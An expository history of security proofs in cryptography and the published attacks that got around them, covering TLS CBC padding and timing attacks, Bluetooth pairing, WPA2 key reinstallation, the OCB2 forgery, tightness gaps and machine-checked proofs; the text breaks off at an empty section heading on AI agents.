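The survey also corrects an error about DSA, a signature standard that the NSA had proposed. In 2004 Koblitz and Menezes had expressed surprise that the NSA's cryptographers hadn't noticed that DSA lacked a security proof, since a small change to what the signer hashes would have made one possible with no real loss of efficiency. In fact the proof would have required much longer signatures, 1,184 bits instead of 320 with a 1,024-bit p and a 160-bit q. This mattered because a proposal at the time could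 be rejected for inefficiency but not for lacking a proof.

Koblitz and Menezes write in the survey that they "are not opposed to proofs in cryptography", only to the hype that often accompanies them. They apply Katz's phrase about snobbery to anyone who would reject such proofs merely because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. They say that writing a proof makes designers more precise, that a correct proof lets testers concentrate on the attacks it doesn't exclude, and that difficulty in finding a reduction can reveal a weak point in the design. They still want cryptographers to give up the terms "proof of security" and "provable security", and they warn that changing a system to make a proof work can open it to attacks that the security definition doesn't cover.

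## Attacks that correct proofs did not cover (2001 to 2019)

Krawczyk's proof for HMQV contained an error, but between 2001 and 2019 researchers also broke several widely used systems whose security theorems were true. The longest series of attacks was against TLS, the protocol that replaced SSL in 1999 and protects web traffic.

### Krawczyk's theorem about TLS

For many years TLS mostly encrypted data with a block cipher in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. The sender cuts the data into blocks x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes

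yᵢ = E(yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ),

where E is the block cipher with its secret key. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies an extra block y₀, the initialization vector (IV). The receiver runs the cipher backwards (D) and computes xᵢ = D(yᵢ) ⊕ yᵢ₋₁.

A TLS sender also appended a tag to the message, computed with a secret key, so that the receiver could detect alterations. The sender then added padding to fill the last block and encrypted everything. The padding was one byte with the value 0, two bytes each with the value 1, three each with the value 2, and so on.

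TLS computes the tag from the message and then encrypts both. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, showed that this order is not secure with every secure cipher, whereas encrypting first and computing the tag from the ciphertext is secure with any secure cipher and any secure tag. His counterexample is an artificial cipher that writes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as 01 or 10, and then applies a one-time pad. An attacker flips both digits of a pair in transit. If the pair was 01, it becomes 10, which still means 1, and the receiver accepts the message. If it was 00, it becomes 11, which has no meaning, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit from the receiver's reaction, even though the cipher has perfect secrecy.

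Krawczyk then proved that the TLS order is secure with CBC. His theorem assumed messages that fill whole blocks, a tag of exactly one block, and a fresh random IV for each message. TLS 1.0 met none of these conditions. He warned that small changes to the encryption could be fatal, but wrote in the abstract that current implementations using CBC "are safe".

### The padding attack

A TLS receiver has to check the padding, and in 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how an attacker can use such a check to read messages. Suppose the attacker has recorded a ciphertext block y and wants the last byte of its plaintext. The attacker sends the receiver a chosen block r followed by y, and the receiver computes D(y) ⊕ r. The padding is valid if the last byte of the result is 0 and invalid for almost any other value.

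Suppose the last plaintext byte is 100, the code for the letter d, and the ciphertext block before y ends in 60. The last byte of D(y) is then 100 ⊕ 60 = 88. The attacker doesn't know this, so they try 0, 1, 2 and so on as the last byte of r. When they reach 88, the receiver computes 88 ⊕ 88 = 0 and accepts the padding. The attacker then recovers the plaintext byte, 88 ⊕ 60 = 100. Next, the attacker changes the last byte of r so that the last decrypted byte is 1, and tries values for the byte before it until the receiver accepts the padding 1, 1. Recovering an eight-byte block this way takes about 1,000 attempts on average, although the block has 2⁶⁴ possible values.

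TLS seemed to have two defences. Receivers encrypted their error messages, so an attacker couldn't tell bad padding from a wrong tag, and they ended the session and discarded the key after any error. In 2003, *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues) showed how to get around both. The server stopped at once if the padding was bad, but went on to check the tag if the padding was good. With the longest message TLS allowed, the average response took 21.6 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.6 for good padding.

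An attacker who lost the session could continue in a new one if a program kept sending the same password in the same position. The email program Outlook Express logged in again for each folder whenever it checked for mail, and seemed to keep doing so despite the errors. For an eight-letter password from a dictionary of 712,786 words, the attacker needed about 166 sessions for an even chance of success. That took about half an hour if Outlook had five folders and checked them every minute.

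Krawczyk's theorem was still true, but it applied to a system without padding. His artificial cipher had leaked information in much the same way, and he had remarked that designers often encode messages before encryption to pad them.

### The 2011 proof and the 2013 attack

The designers of TLS 1.1 (2006) told receivers to check the tag even if the padding was bad and to report both errors identically. A receiver that finds bad padding can't tell where the message ends, so the designers recommended assuming there was no padding. The receiver then computes the tag over a slightly longer message, which takes slightly more time. The designers knew about this timing difference and wrote that "it is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

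*Tag Size Does Matter* (Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2011) gave the first security proof for CBC encryption as TLS actually used it, including its padding. It also set a stricter goal, that an adversary should not be able to tell a short message from a longer one when the sender adds extra padding to hide the message's length.

Paterson and his co-authors found that this fails when tags are short. An optional extension to TLS allowed 10-byte tags. With 16-byte blocks, the message YES, its tag and extra padding might fill two blocks, ending in 19 bytes with the value 18. An attacker deletes the second block and alters the IV so that the last three bytes of the first block change from 18 to 2. These bytes are valid padding, so the receiver accepts the message. The message NO is one byte shorter and ends in 20 bytes with the value 19. The same change leaves the last four bytes of the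 first block as 19, 3, 3, 3, which is invalid padding, so the receiver rejects the message. The researchers knew of no vulnerable program at the time.

With longer tags, the theorem holds as long as receivers never reveal why they rejected a message, either explicitly or through timing. Paterson and colleagues stated this condition but still recommended that TLS abandon the design. Bristol Crypto's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012) reports that Shrimpton said in a talk in early 2012 that TLS was provably secure with three caveats, one of which was that the model had to be right.

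AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* (2013) showed that real programs did not meet the condition. The attack exploited the small timing difference that the designers of TLS 1.1 had accepted. The hash function used for the tag processes its input in 64-byte pieces and needs nine bytes for bookkeeping, so 55 bytes of input fit into one piece but 56 need two. The input consists of 13 header bytes and the message. Suppose the attacker sends 64 bytes of ciphertext and the tag is 20 bytes long.

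| Padding the receiver finds | Message length after removing tag and padding | Input including header | Pieces to hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 44 | 57 | 2 |
| One valid byte (0) | 43 | 56 | 2 |
| Two valid bytes (1, 1) | 42 | 55 | 1 |

Processing the extra piece takes a few hundred processor cycles, well under a millionth of a second. An attacker on the same local network can still detect the delay by averaging many measurements, and can then read the block much as in the 2003 attack. AlFardan and Paterson needed about 2²³ (8 million) sessions per block. They estimated that malicious code in the victim's browser could reduce this to about 2¹³ (8,000) sessions per byte of a login cookie. Other researchers had noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

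In their answers to common questions, AlFardan and Paterson wrote that the attack was not a significant danger to ordinary users in its current form. The makers of OpenSSL and several other programs released patches anyway. AlFardan and Paterson maintained that their attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem and only limited where it applied. Koblitz and Menezes said more bluntly that the theorem did not apply to practice. They were right about the programs of early 2013, but the theorem does apply to a program whose patch removes the timing difference.

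### BEAST, POODLE and the end of CBC

Two other attacks succeeded because people kept using old versions. In TLS 1.0 the IV of each message was the last ciphertext block of the previous one, so an attacker could know it in advance. Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used this in their BEAST attack of 2011. Suppose the attacker has seen yᵢ = E(yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ) and guesses that xᵢ is g. The attacker gets the victim's browser to send a message that begins with g ⊕ yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ IV. The browser XORs this with the IV and encrypts g ⊕ yᵢ₋₁, and if the result equals yᵢ, the guess was right. The attacker can shift the position of the secret so that only one byte of the block is unknown, which leaves at most 256 guesses.

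Krawczyk's theorem assumed fresh random IVs, and TLS 1.1 had required them since 2006. But Cryptography Engineering's *On the (provable) security of TLS* (2012) notes that people mostly ignored the problem until someone exploited it. Upgrades were slow in general, and in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2, the newest version.

POODLE, published in 2014, attacked SSL 3.0. Many browsers still fell back to that version when a newer one seemed to fail, and an attacker could cause the failure. In SSL 3.0 the last byte of the padding gave its length, and the other padding bytes could be anything. The attacker waits for a message whose last block is all padding and replaces that block with a copy of the encrypted block they want to read. About once in 256 tries, the copy's last byte decrypts to the right length and the receiver accepts the message. The attacker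 can then work out the last byte of the original block.

TLS 1.3 (2018) has no CBC encryption. It allows only methods that combine encryption and authentication in a single design, such as AES in Galois/Counter Mode.

### Bluetooth pairing

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a key using the elliptic-curve version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each device sends a public point, which has coordinates x and y, and multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same point and use its x-coordinate as the key. To expose an attacker who swaps the public points, each device displays a six-digit number computed from them, and the user confirms that the numbers match. This check was meant to limit such an attacker to a one-in-a-million chance of success.

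In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, Lindell (2009) gave what he called a rigorous proof that this method is secure. Koblitz and Menezes explain that he treated the curve as an abstract group, whose members have no coordinates. The devices in his version therefore compute the six digits from whole points, whereas real devices use only the x-coordinates.

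In 2018 Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* turned this difference into an attack. The attacker intercepts both public points and changes their y-coordinates to 0. The displayed numbers still match because the x-coordinates are unchanged. The altered points lie on different curves, but the devices don't detect this, as in Menezes's attack on HMQV. Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the group's zero element, so multiplying the point by an even number gives zero and multiplying it by an odd number gives the point back.

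| Alice's secret number | Bob's secret number | Alice computes | Bob computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Zero | Zero | Both use a key the attacker knows |
| Even | Odd | Zero | Alice's altered point | Keys differ and pairing fails |
| Odd | Even | Bob's altered point | Zero | Keys differ and pairing fails |
| Odd | Odd | Bob's altered point | Alice's altered point | Keys differ and pairing fails |

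The four cases are equally likely, so the attack works a quarter of the time. An attacker who also intercepts the later messages, in which the devices confirm their keys, can succeed half the time.

A simple check that the received point lies on the right curve would have stopped the attack. The standard listed this check as one of three optional defences against an older attack, which recovers a device's private key over many pairings. Most manufacturers instead changed the private key from time to time. This worked against the older attack, but the new one needs only one pairing. None of the implementations that Biham and Neumann tested made the check.

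### Key reinstallation in WPA2

WPA2, which replaced WEP for protecting wireless networks, begins with a four-message exchange in which a device and an access point confirm that they share a secret and derive a fresh key from it. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that this key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption without contradicting either result.

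The device installs the key when it receives the third message and starts counting the packets it sends. It encrypts each packet by XORing it with a stream computed from the key and the count. The attacker blocks the device's reply to the third message, which makes the access point send that message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and restarts the count. Its next packets reuse the earlier streams, which is as dangerous as reusing a one-time pad. Some Android and Linux devices installed an all-zero key the second time, because they had already erased the real one from memory.

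Changhua He and colleagues had analyzed the message exchange, but their model did not include key installation. Manufacturers could fix the problem with a small update that stopped devices from installing the same key twice.

### Duplicate signatures

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's 1984 definition of signature security rules out forgeries under Alice's public key, but it allows Bob to take a signature Alice has made and construct his own new key pair under which the same signature is valid. There seemed to be no reason to do this in 1984, since people thought of digital signatures as a replacement for handwritten ones.

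Koblitz and Menezes describe an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers, and the winner claims the prize by presenting a public key that verifies the winning signature. Suppose Alice has the RSA key N = 77 and e = 7, and the hash of her number is 51. Her signature is 2, because 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77. After the draw, Bob registers the key N = 8,141 (7 × 1,163) and e = 13. Since 2¹³ = 8,192 also leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 8,141, Alice's signature is valid under Bob's key and he can claim her prize. With full-size numbers, Bob must pick primes that make it easy to find a suitable exponent. The attack fails if everyone must use the same exponent, although one might expect more varied keys to be safer.

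In 2015 the programmer Andrew Ayer found a way to use this against the draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues free certificates to websites. To prove control of a site, its owner signed a challenge from Let's Encrypt and published the signature. An attacker could request a certificate for the same site, receive a different challenge, and construct a key under which the owner's published signature was valid for the new challenge. With the resulting certificate, the attacker could have impersonated the site. Let's Encrypt changed the protocol before launching it.

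Signers could prevent such attacks by including their public key in every message they sign, if receivers check for it. The 1984 definition doesn't require this, so a designer who works only from the definition has no reason to add it. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping such extra steps as a safety margin.

### Side channels

The padding attacks of 2003 and 2013 relied on timing, and Manger's attack on OAEP could also use it. Attackers can also measure a device's power consumption or radio emissions, or disturb the device and see what changes. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes argued that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack.

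Some theorists have tried to cover all side channels at once with security models that let the adversary learn a limited amount of secret information, such as half the bits of the private key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee a real device will stay within the limit, because the leakage depends on the hardware, the software and how close the attacker is. Systems designed to tolerate such leakage also tend to be slower and more complicated, and the complexity gives attackers more to exploit. Koblitz and Menezes see no alternative to countering each kind of leak separately.

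These countermeasures can conflict. A device may take longer to process a 1 in its key than a 0, so programmers sometimes add a dummy step for each 0 to make the times equal. An attacker who can disturb the device during one step can then check whether the output is still correct. If it is, the step was a dummy and the key has a 0 there.

The case against a general definition is convincing, but timing is easier to handle than most side channels. Programmers can write code that performs the same steps whatever the secret data are, and the better patches in 2013 were meant to do this.

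### Did the definitions catch up?

A defender of proofs could read these attacks as Barak read the HMQV dispute, and argue that each break led to a better definition and that analysts learned from the theorems where to look.

The later history of TLS supports this. In 2011, Paterson and his colleagues stated the condition their theorem needed, and two years later Paterson and AlFardan broke the protocol by exploiting a failure of that condition. The 2011 team also showed that short tags were dangerous before anyone was known to have deployed them.

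The other cases support it less well. Vaudenay's padding attack came nine years before the proof that took padding into account. Comparing Krawczyk's conditions with TLS 1.0 could have revealed that the IVs were wrong, and comparing Lindell's protocol with the Bluetooth standard could have revealed the missing coordinates. But the attack on Bluetooth came nine years after Lindell's proof, and the attack on WPA2 came twelve years after its proof. A theorem helps analysts find such gaps only if someone compares its description with the deployed system in detail.

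For CBC encryption in TLS, the sequence did converge. The timing difference shrank from two milliseconds to less than a microsecond. In 2003 an attacker needed about 4,000 sessions for an even chance of reading a random eight-byte block, and in 2013 about 8 million to read a 16-byte block reliably. The sequence ended when the designers of TLS 1.3 dropped the construction, 17 years after Krawczyk had recommended a more robust order of encryption and authentication. Its replacement, Galois/Counter Mode, fails if a sender uses the same count twice with one key, the same mistake that WPA2 devices made. In 2019 researchers also found a reflection attack on a different part of TLS 1.3.

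Bluetooth has not converged in this way. Lindell's proof covered only one of several pairing methods. According to Pomcor's *Has Bluetooth Become Secure* (2015), Lindell also found that an eavesdropper could break another method, in which the user types in a six-digit passkey, in less than a second. The eavesdropper can then use the passkey if the device keeps the same one. Attackers can also combine the two methods by pairing with one device by comparing numbers and with the other by passkey, and getting the user to type the first device's number into the second. Fischlin and Sanina's *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* (2021) concluded that such attacks make it impossible to prove that Bluetooth as a whole authenticates devices. It proves only the weaker result that the keys for later connections stay secret if no attacker interferes when two devices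 first connect.

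## Wrong proofs, weak guarantees and machine checking (2001 to 2026)

The theorems about TLS, Bluetooth and WPA2 were true, but some other systems had proofs that were wrong. Others had correct proofs that guaranteed almost nothing once someone put realistic numbers into them. Computers can now check proofs line by line, and AI models have made proofs of this kind much easier to write, which helps with some of these problems more than others.

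### Ten flawed proofs

Nobody in the 2007 dispute had counted the wrong proofs. In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes gave a partial list of ten major security claims whose proofs were wrong, all concerning systems of practical importance.

| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Flaw published | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP padding | Bellare and Rogaway, 1994 | Shoup, 2002 | 8 |
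| Signature schemes | Coron, 2002 | Kakvi and Kiltz, 2012 | 10 |
| Identity-based encryption, in which a name or address serves as the public key | Boneh and Franklin, 2003 | Galindo, 2005 | 2 |
| Galois/Counter Mode | McGrew and Viega, 2004 | Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012 | 8 |
| HMQV | Krawczyk, 2005 | Menezes, 2007 | 2 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC, which compute message tags | Bellare, Pietrzak and Rogaway, 2005; Pietrzak, 2006 | Jha and Nandi, 2016 | 11 and 10 |
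| Triple encryption | Bellare and Rogaway, 2006 | Gaži and Maurer, 2009 | 3 |
| XLS, which adapts a cipher to messages of odd lengths | Ristenpart and Rogaway, 2007 | Nandi, 2014 | 7 |
| Tweakable encryption | McGrew and Fluhrer, 2007 | Chakraborty, Hernández-Jiménez and Sarkar, 2015 | 8 |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | Coron, Patarin and Seurin, 2008 | Holenstein, Künzler and Tessaro, 2011 | 3 |

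Six of the ten flaws took seven years or more to reach print. Publication dates overstate the delay in at least two cases, because Shoup found the gap in OAEP's proof in 2000 and Menezes answered Krawczyk within two weeks.

The table doesn't give a failure rate, because Koblitz and Menezes chose notable cases and did not count the correct proofs. They also list several dozen less prominent flawed proofs. By their count, seven of the table's ten proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, so obscure venues don't explain the flaws. They blame deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. In the 2006 paper that contains the flawed proof about triple encryption, Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

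The mistakes can be very small. One proof, which is not in the table, concerned a quick way to check many RSA signatures at once. The proof works only if all the messages are different, and it did not state that condition. The receiver multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to the public exponent, and compares the result with the product of the message hashes. Suppose the modulus is 55, the exponent is 3, and the signer has signed a message with hash 8. The signature is 2, because 2³ = 8. An attacker can change this signature to 14 and add three copies of an unsigned message with hash 7, each with the signature 1. The signatures multiply to 14, and 14³ = 2,744. The hashes multiply to 8 × 7 × 7 × 7, which is also 2,744, so the receiver accepts the batch.

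### OCB2

OCB (offset codebook) uses a block cipher such as AES to encrypt and authenticate a message at the same time, and is about as fast as encryption alone. Phillip Rogaway and three colleagues published the first version in 2001. Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004, with a proof that anyone who broke it would also have found a weakness in the cipher, and it became part of an international (ISO) standard in 2009. Other cryptographers examined the OCB family for years and found attacks that matched the limits stated in the theorems, and attacks that worked when users broke the rules, for example by reusing a number that should never repeat.

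In the autumn of 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtains one suitable encrypted message can forge another. The attack needs almost no computation and works with any block cipher.

An OCB2 sender encrypts a number N, which must not repeat, to get a secret block L = E(N), and uses multiples of L as masks. Addition in this arithmetic is XOR, so 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L. The sender encrypts short messages as follows, where ℓ is the block that records the length of a full final block.

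| Message | Ciphertext | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| One block, M | M ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) | E(M ⊕ 6L) |
| Two blocks, M₁ and M₂ | C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L) | E(M₁ ⊕ M₂ ⊕ 12L) |

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, gives the shortest version of the attack:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is ℓ. The second block can be anything the attacker knows.
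2. The attacker computes M₂ ⊕ C₂, which equals E(ℓ ⊕ 4L).
3. The attacker sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ with the same N, and gives E(ℓ ⊕ 4L) as its tag.
4. The receiver XORs the block with E(ℓ ⊕ 2L). Because C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L, the result is the message ℓ ⊕ 2L.
5. The receiver computes the tag for this message, E(ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L). This equals E(ℓ ⊕ 4L), so the receiver accepts the forgery.

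The forged message is meaningless, but an attacker who sees it learns L. Since L is the encryption of N, the attacker has an input to the block cipher and the matching output, and can use them to forge messages of their choice. Within weeks Bertram Poettering attacked the confidentiality of OCB2 as well, and *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed how to recover plaintexts. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that OCB3, which Rogaway had been recommending for years, seemed safe.

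The error was in how Rogaway joined two correct results. For most blocks, OCB2 masks both the input and the output of the cipher. For the last block and the tag, it masks only the input, which saves a little computation. Rogaway proved that this combination is secure as long as the adversary never asks for decryptions of the input-only kind and never uses the same mask in both ways. He separately proved OCB2 secure if its masked cipher is ideal. To connect the two results, he had to show that an attack on OCB2 always meets those two conditions. His paper treated this step only briefly, and it is false. In the attack, the sender uses the mask 2L on both the input and the output for the first of two blocks, and the receiver then uses it on only the input for the single block of the forgery.

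The security definition made the mistake easier to miss. In the 2004 version, the adversary outputs its forgery at the end, and the forgery's validity is checked outside the game, so the proof never had to simulate the decryption that breaks the second rule.

OCB1 and OCB3 compute the last block's mask differently and escape the attack. OCB2 is easy to repair by masking the output of the last block too, but the longer *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards. OCB3 later turned out to have a smaller flaw. According to *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, its proof depends on an unstated condition, which fails if users choose short values for N. They can then lose both secrecy and authentication until they change the key.

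### Repair or withdrawal

When a proof turns out to be wrong, someone may find a correct proof of the same theorem, or of a weaker one that is still good enough. Koblitz and Menezes recommend assuming the worst until someone does. They also argue that cryptographers who call proofs essential can't consistently call errors in them unimportant.

Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and various co-authors found more flawed proofs than anyone else in the survey. The survey describes the outcome for about ten of them, which gives some idea of how these cases end.

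| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Someone proved the original claim correctly | EMAC, another tag method, a scheme that signs and encrypts together, a hash construction |
| Someone proved a weaker claim | CBC-MAC |
| The authors fixed the proof by requiring a new kind of hash function, but gave no practical example of one | POEx |
| New attacks showed that the claimed security level was wrong | LightMAC+, COBRA |
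| The scheme was completely insecure | PAE, which its authors later modified, and XLS |

XLS extends a cipher that handles only whole blocks so that it can also encrypt messages that end in a partial block. It had a security proof for seven years before Nandi's attack led to its withdrawal. The ideal-cipher result in the first table survived, but with more rounds. The original claim was that six rounds of a certain construction were enough, whereas the corrected theorem uses fourteen and has a large tightness gap.

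In about four of these ten cases the claim itself was false, so repair is common but far from certain. Nandi may well have looked for proofs that seemed breakable, so the share of false claims among all flawed proofs could be lower.

### A theorem about HMAC

A correct proof can also mislead its author. HMAC is a popular way to compute message tags with a hash function, and NMAC is a close relative that is easier to analyze. Both rely on a compression function f, which mixes one block of the message into a running value of c bits (128 for MD5). In 2006 Bellare proved that if f with a secret starting value is hard to tell from a random function, then NMAC is too.

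To find out what this meant in practice, Bellare considered the best general attack on f he knew, guessing the key. He concluded that NMAC is secure up to about 2^(c/2)/r queries for messages of r blocks. With MD5 and messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, this is 2⁶⁴/2²⁰ = 2⁴⁴ queries.

Koblitz and Menezes found a problem with this calculation in 2012. Bellare's reduction uses two messages that maximize a certain probability. These messages exist, but nobody knows a feasible way to find them. If we allow the reduction to use such information, we have to assume that f resists algorithms that also have it, and those algorithms do much better than guessing the key.

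Suppose f had only 16 possible keys. For a typical input, the fifth bit of the output would be 1 under about eight of them, but for some unusual input it might be 1 under 12. An attacker who knows that input can try to tell f from a random function by asking for the output there and guessing f if the fifth bit is 1. That bit is 1 three quarters of the time for f and half the time for a random function. With 2¹²⁸ keys, the bias is tiny and finding the input is hopeless, but an algorithm with the input built in still exists. Its advantage is around 2⁻⁶⁴, whereas a single guess at the key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

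The theorem's bound on the adversary's success grows roughly as q² × r × ε, where q is the number of queries and ε is the chance that an adversary making little effort can tell f from a random function.

| Attack on f that the user considers | ε for MD5 and r = 2²⁰ | Queries at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing keys for about r steps | 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸ | 2⁴⁴ |
| Using the built-in input | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2²² |

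The guarantee therefore holds for at most 2²² queries, about four million. Koblitz and Menezes consider even this figure optimistic, because better algorithms of the same kind may exist. For the hash function SHA-1, the figure falls from 2⁶⁰ to at most 2³⁰.

Bellare replied in an email that his way of stating results had always included such algorithms, and that he had expected readers to know this. Many theorists prefer to include them because the conclusion then covers stronger adversaries. But including them also makes the assumption stronger, and the stronger assumption is hard to test because cryptanalysts look for attacks that people can carry out. The calculation shows only that the 2006 theorem doesn't support the figure of 2⁴⁴, and it doesn't give an attack on NMAC or HMAC.

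### Gaps of 2⁴¹⁶ and 2⁵⁰⁴

A similar oversight affected WOTS-PRF, a method for signing a single message. For typical settings, the tightness gap in its proof includes a factor κ⁶³, where κ is the largest number of keys under which the scheme's basic function maps some input to the same output. The designers argued that κ is at most 2, which would make the factor at most 2⁶³, but their argument also relied on an input that nobody can find. For a random function with 256-bit keys and outputs, the expected value of κ is 98, and 98⁶³ is about 2⁴¹⁶.

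The largest gap in the survey concerns learning with errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. A theorem by Oded Regev links typical cases of this problem to the hardest cases of another, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For one realistic choice of parameters, Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues calculated that an algorithm that solves the equations in time T gives a quantum algorithm for the lattice problem that takes time 2⁵⁰⁴ × T. An attack of 2¹²⁸ steps would thus give an algorithm of 2⁶³² steps, which is too slow to cast doubt on the hardness of the lattice problem. Engineers therefore can't use the theorem to choose key lengths, but it still offers a qualitative reason to think that typical cases are not especially weak, unlike the disguised knapsacks of Merkle and Hellman.

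Designers often state a theorem only for "sufficiently long" keys, which hides how weak the guarantee can be at the lengths used in practice. One old method generates random bits by repeated squaring, and people read its accompanying formula as allowing nine bits of output per step with a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put these values into one of the exact theorems, it guaranteed security only against adversaries with a negative running time.

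Errors in gaps also spread from one proof to another. The proof for XMSS-T, another signature scheme, required a function on 256-bit strings for which every output it produces comes from at least two inputs. For a random function, about 37% of possible outputs come from exactly one. Correcting the proof could increase the gap by a factor of about 2⁶⁰. By the time the error was found, the designers of SPHINCS+, a candidate for a new NIST signature standard, had relied on the result and understated their own gap. Two of them later addressed the problem.

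### Does a large gap matter?

Users of systems with loose proofs often reply that nobody knows an attack to match the gap, and they are frequently right. For example, Coron's better reduction showed that most of the original gap for full-domain hash came from the proof. Koblitz and Menezes accept that a convincing informal argument can sometimes justify ignoring a gap, and they give an example in which following the proofs would be foolish. With elliptic-curve encryption, a tight argument shows that attacking any one user is as hard as attacking a chosen user, provided that everyone uses the same curve. No such argument is known if each user has a different curve, but it would be strange if using different curves made the users less safe.

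Sometimes the gap does match an attack. Proofs about message tags often cover a single user, and extending them to n users adds a gap of a factor of n. In several of these systems, an attacker who will accept any of the n accounts can break into one about n times faster. With a million users, that reduces security by 20 bits.

The signature scheme MQDSS shows the danger more clearly. Its security rests on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations, and its proof applies only to sufficiently large parameters. The designers therefore chose the parameters from the fastest known way to solve the equations, and claimed 128 bits of security in a submission to NIST. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures without solving the equations, in about 2⁹⁵ operations, some 8.6 billion times fewer than claimed. The proof did not rule out such a shortcut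 at those parameters, as a tight proof would have.

Relying on a system despite a large tightness gap can be reasonable if cryptanalysts have studied the whole scheme. Studying only the underlying problem isn't enough, because a loose proof doesn't rule out attacks that break the scheme without first solving that problem.

### Checking proofs by machine

Computers can eliminate plain errors of reasoning if people write proofs in a form that a program can check. Cryptographers usually write such proofs as a series of games. The first game is the real attack, and each later game changes a single detail of the one before, until the adversary can win only by luck. They prove a limit on how much each change affects the adversary's chances, and the sum of these limits bounds how much better than luck the adversary can do in the real attack.

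For example, suppose a sender encrypts each 128-bit message by choosing a random 128-bit number r and XORing the message with F(r), where F is a cipher with a secret key.

1. In the first game, the adversary attacks this system by trying to tell which of two messages the sender encrypted.
2. In the second game, a random function replaces F. If this changes the adversary's chances by more than ε, the adversary can serve as a test that distinguishes the cipher from a random function.
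3. In the third game, the sender uses a fresh random block for every message, even if r repeats. This matters only if r does repeat, and among q messages the chance of that is at most q²/2¹²⁹.
4. Each message now has its own one-time pad, so the adversary can only guess.

The adversary's advantage in the first game is therefore at most ε + q²/2¹²⁹. For 2⁴⁰ messages, the second term is 2⁻⁴⁹.

Two of the main tools are CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt. CryptoVerif searches for a suitable sequence of permitted changes, with hints from the user where necessary. EasyCrypt leaves more to the user, who writes each game as a short program and argues how two programs are related. The tool then checks the argument. Neither tool lets the user skip a step because it looks obvious. The faulty step in OCB2's proof was a replacement like the one in the second game above, and it was valid only for an adversary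 that followed the rules. A tool would have required a proof that the rules were followed, and Inoue and Minematsu's attack shows that no such proof exists.

The early tools were unimpressive. In 2006 Bruno Blanchet and David Pointcheval presented an automatic proof for full-domain hash. Koblitz concluded that it formalized an intuitive argument but lacked the simulated interaction between forger and reduction that makes Bellare and Rogaway's proof convincing. Their prover had 14,800 lines of code. By 2013 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues had written and verified a working version of TLS 1.2 in about 5,000 lines, including many details that handwritten proofs usually omit. They did not cover timing attacks or calculate exact security levels.

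### TLS 1.3 and the reflection attack

Bhargavan, Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for TLS 1.3, published in 2017. It did not consider attacks that push users back to an older version of the protocol. It included an option in which the two sides already share a secret key, either from an earlier connection or given to them in advance. Other researchers analyzed the same option by hand and with a different automatic tool.

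In March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron nevertheless found an attack on it. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key and either can start a connection.

1. Alice starts a connection to Bob. Her first message shows that she knows the key.
2. The attacker intercepts the message and sends it back to Alice's own computer, which also accepts connections from Bob.
3. Alice's computer sees that the sender knows the key, concludes that it must be Bob, and replies.
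4. The attacker passes the reply to the program that started the connection, which also concludes that it is talking to Bob.

The attacker never learns the key and can't read the messages, but Alice is connected to herself while she thinks she is talking to Bob. If she sends a command to delete Bob's copy of a file, she deletes her own.

The attack depends on one computer using the same key both as client and as server. According to Drucker and Gueron, it went unnoticed because of gaps in the automated analysis and the handwritten proofs. They warned that automatic tools can give incomplete results if their model leaves out an assumption. A checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the model, but a person still has to think of including a participant who plays both roles.

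### AI agents and published constructions

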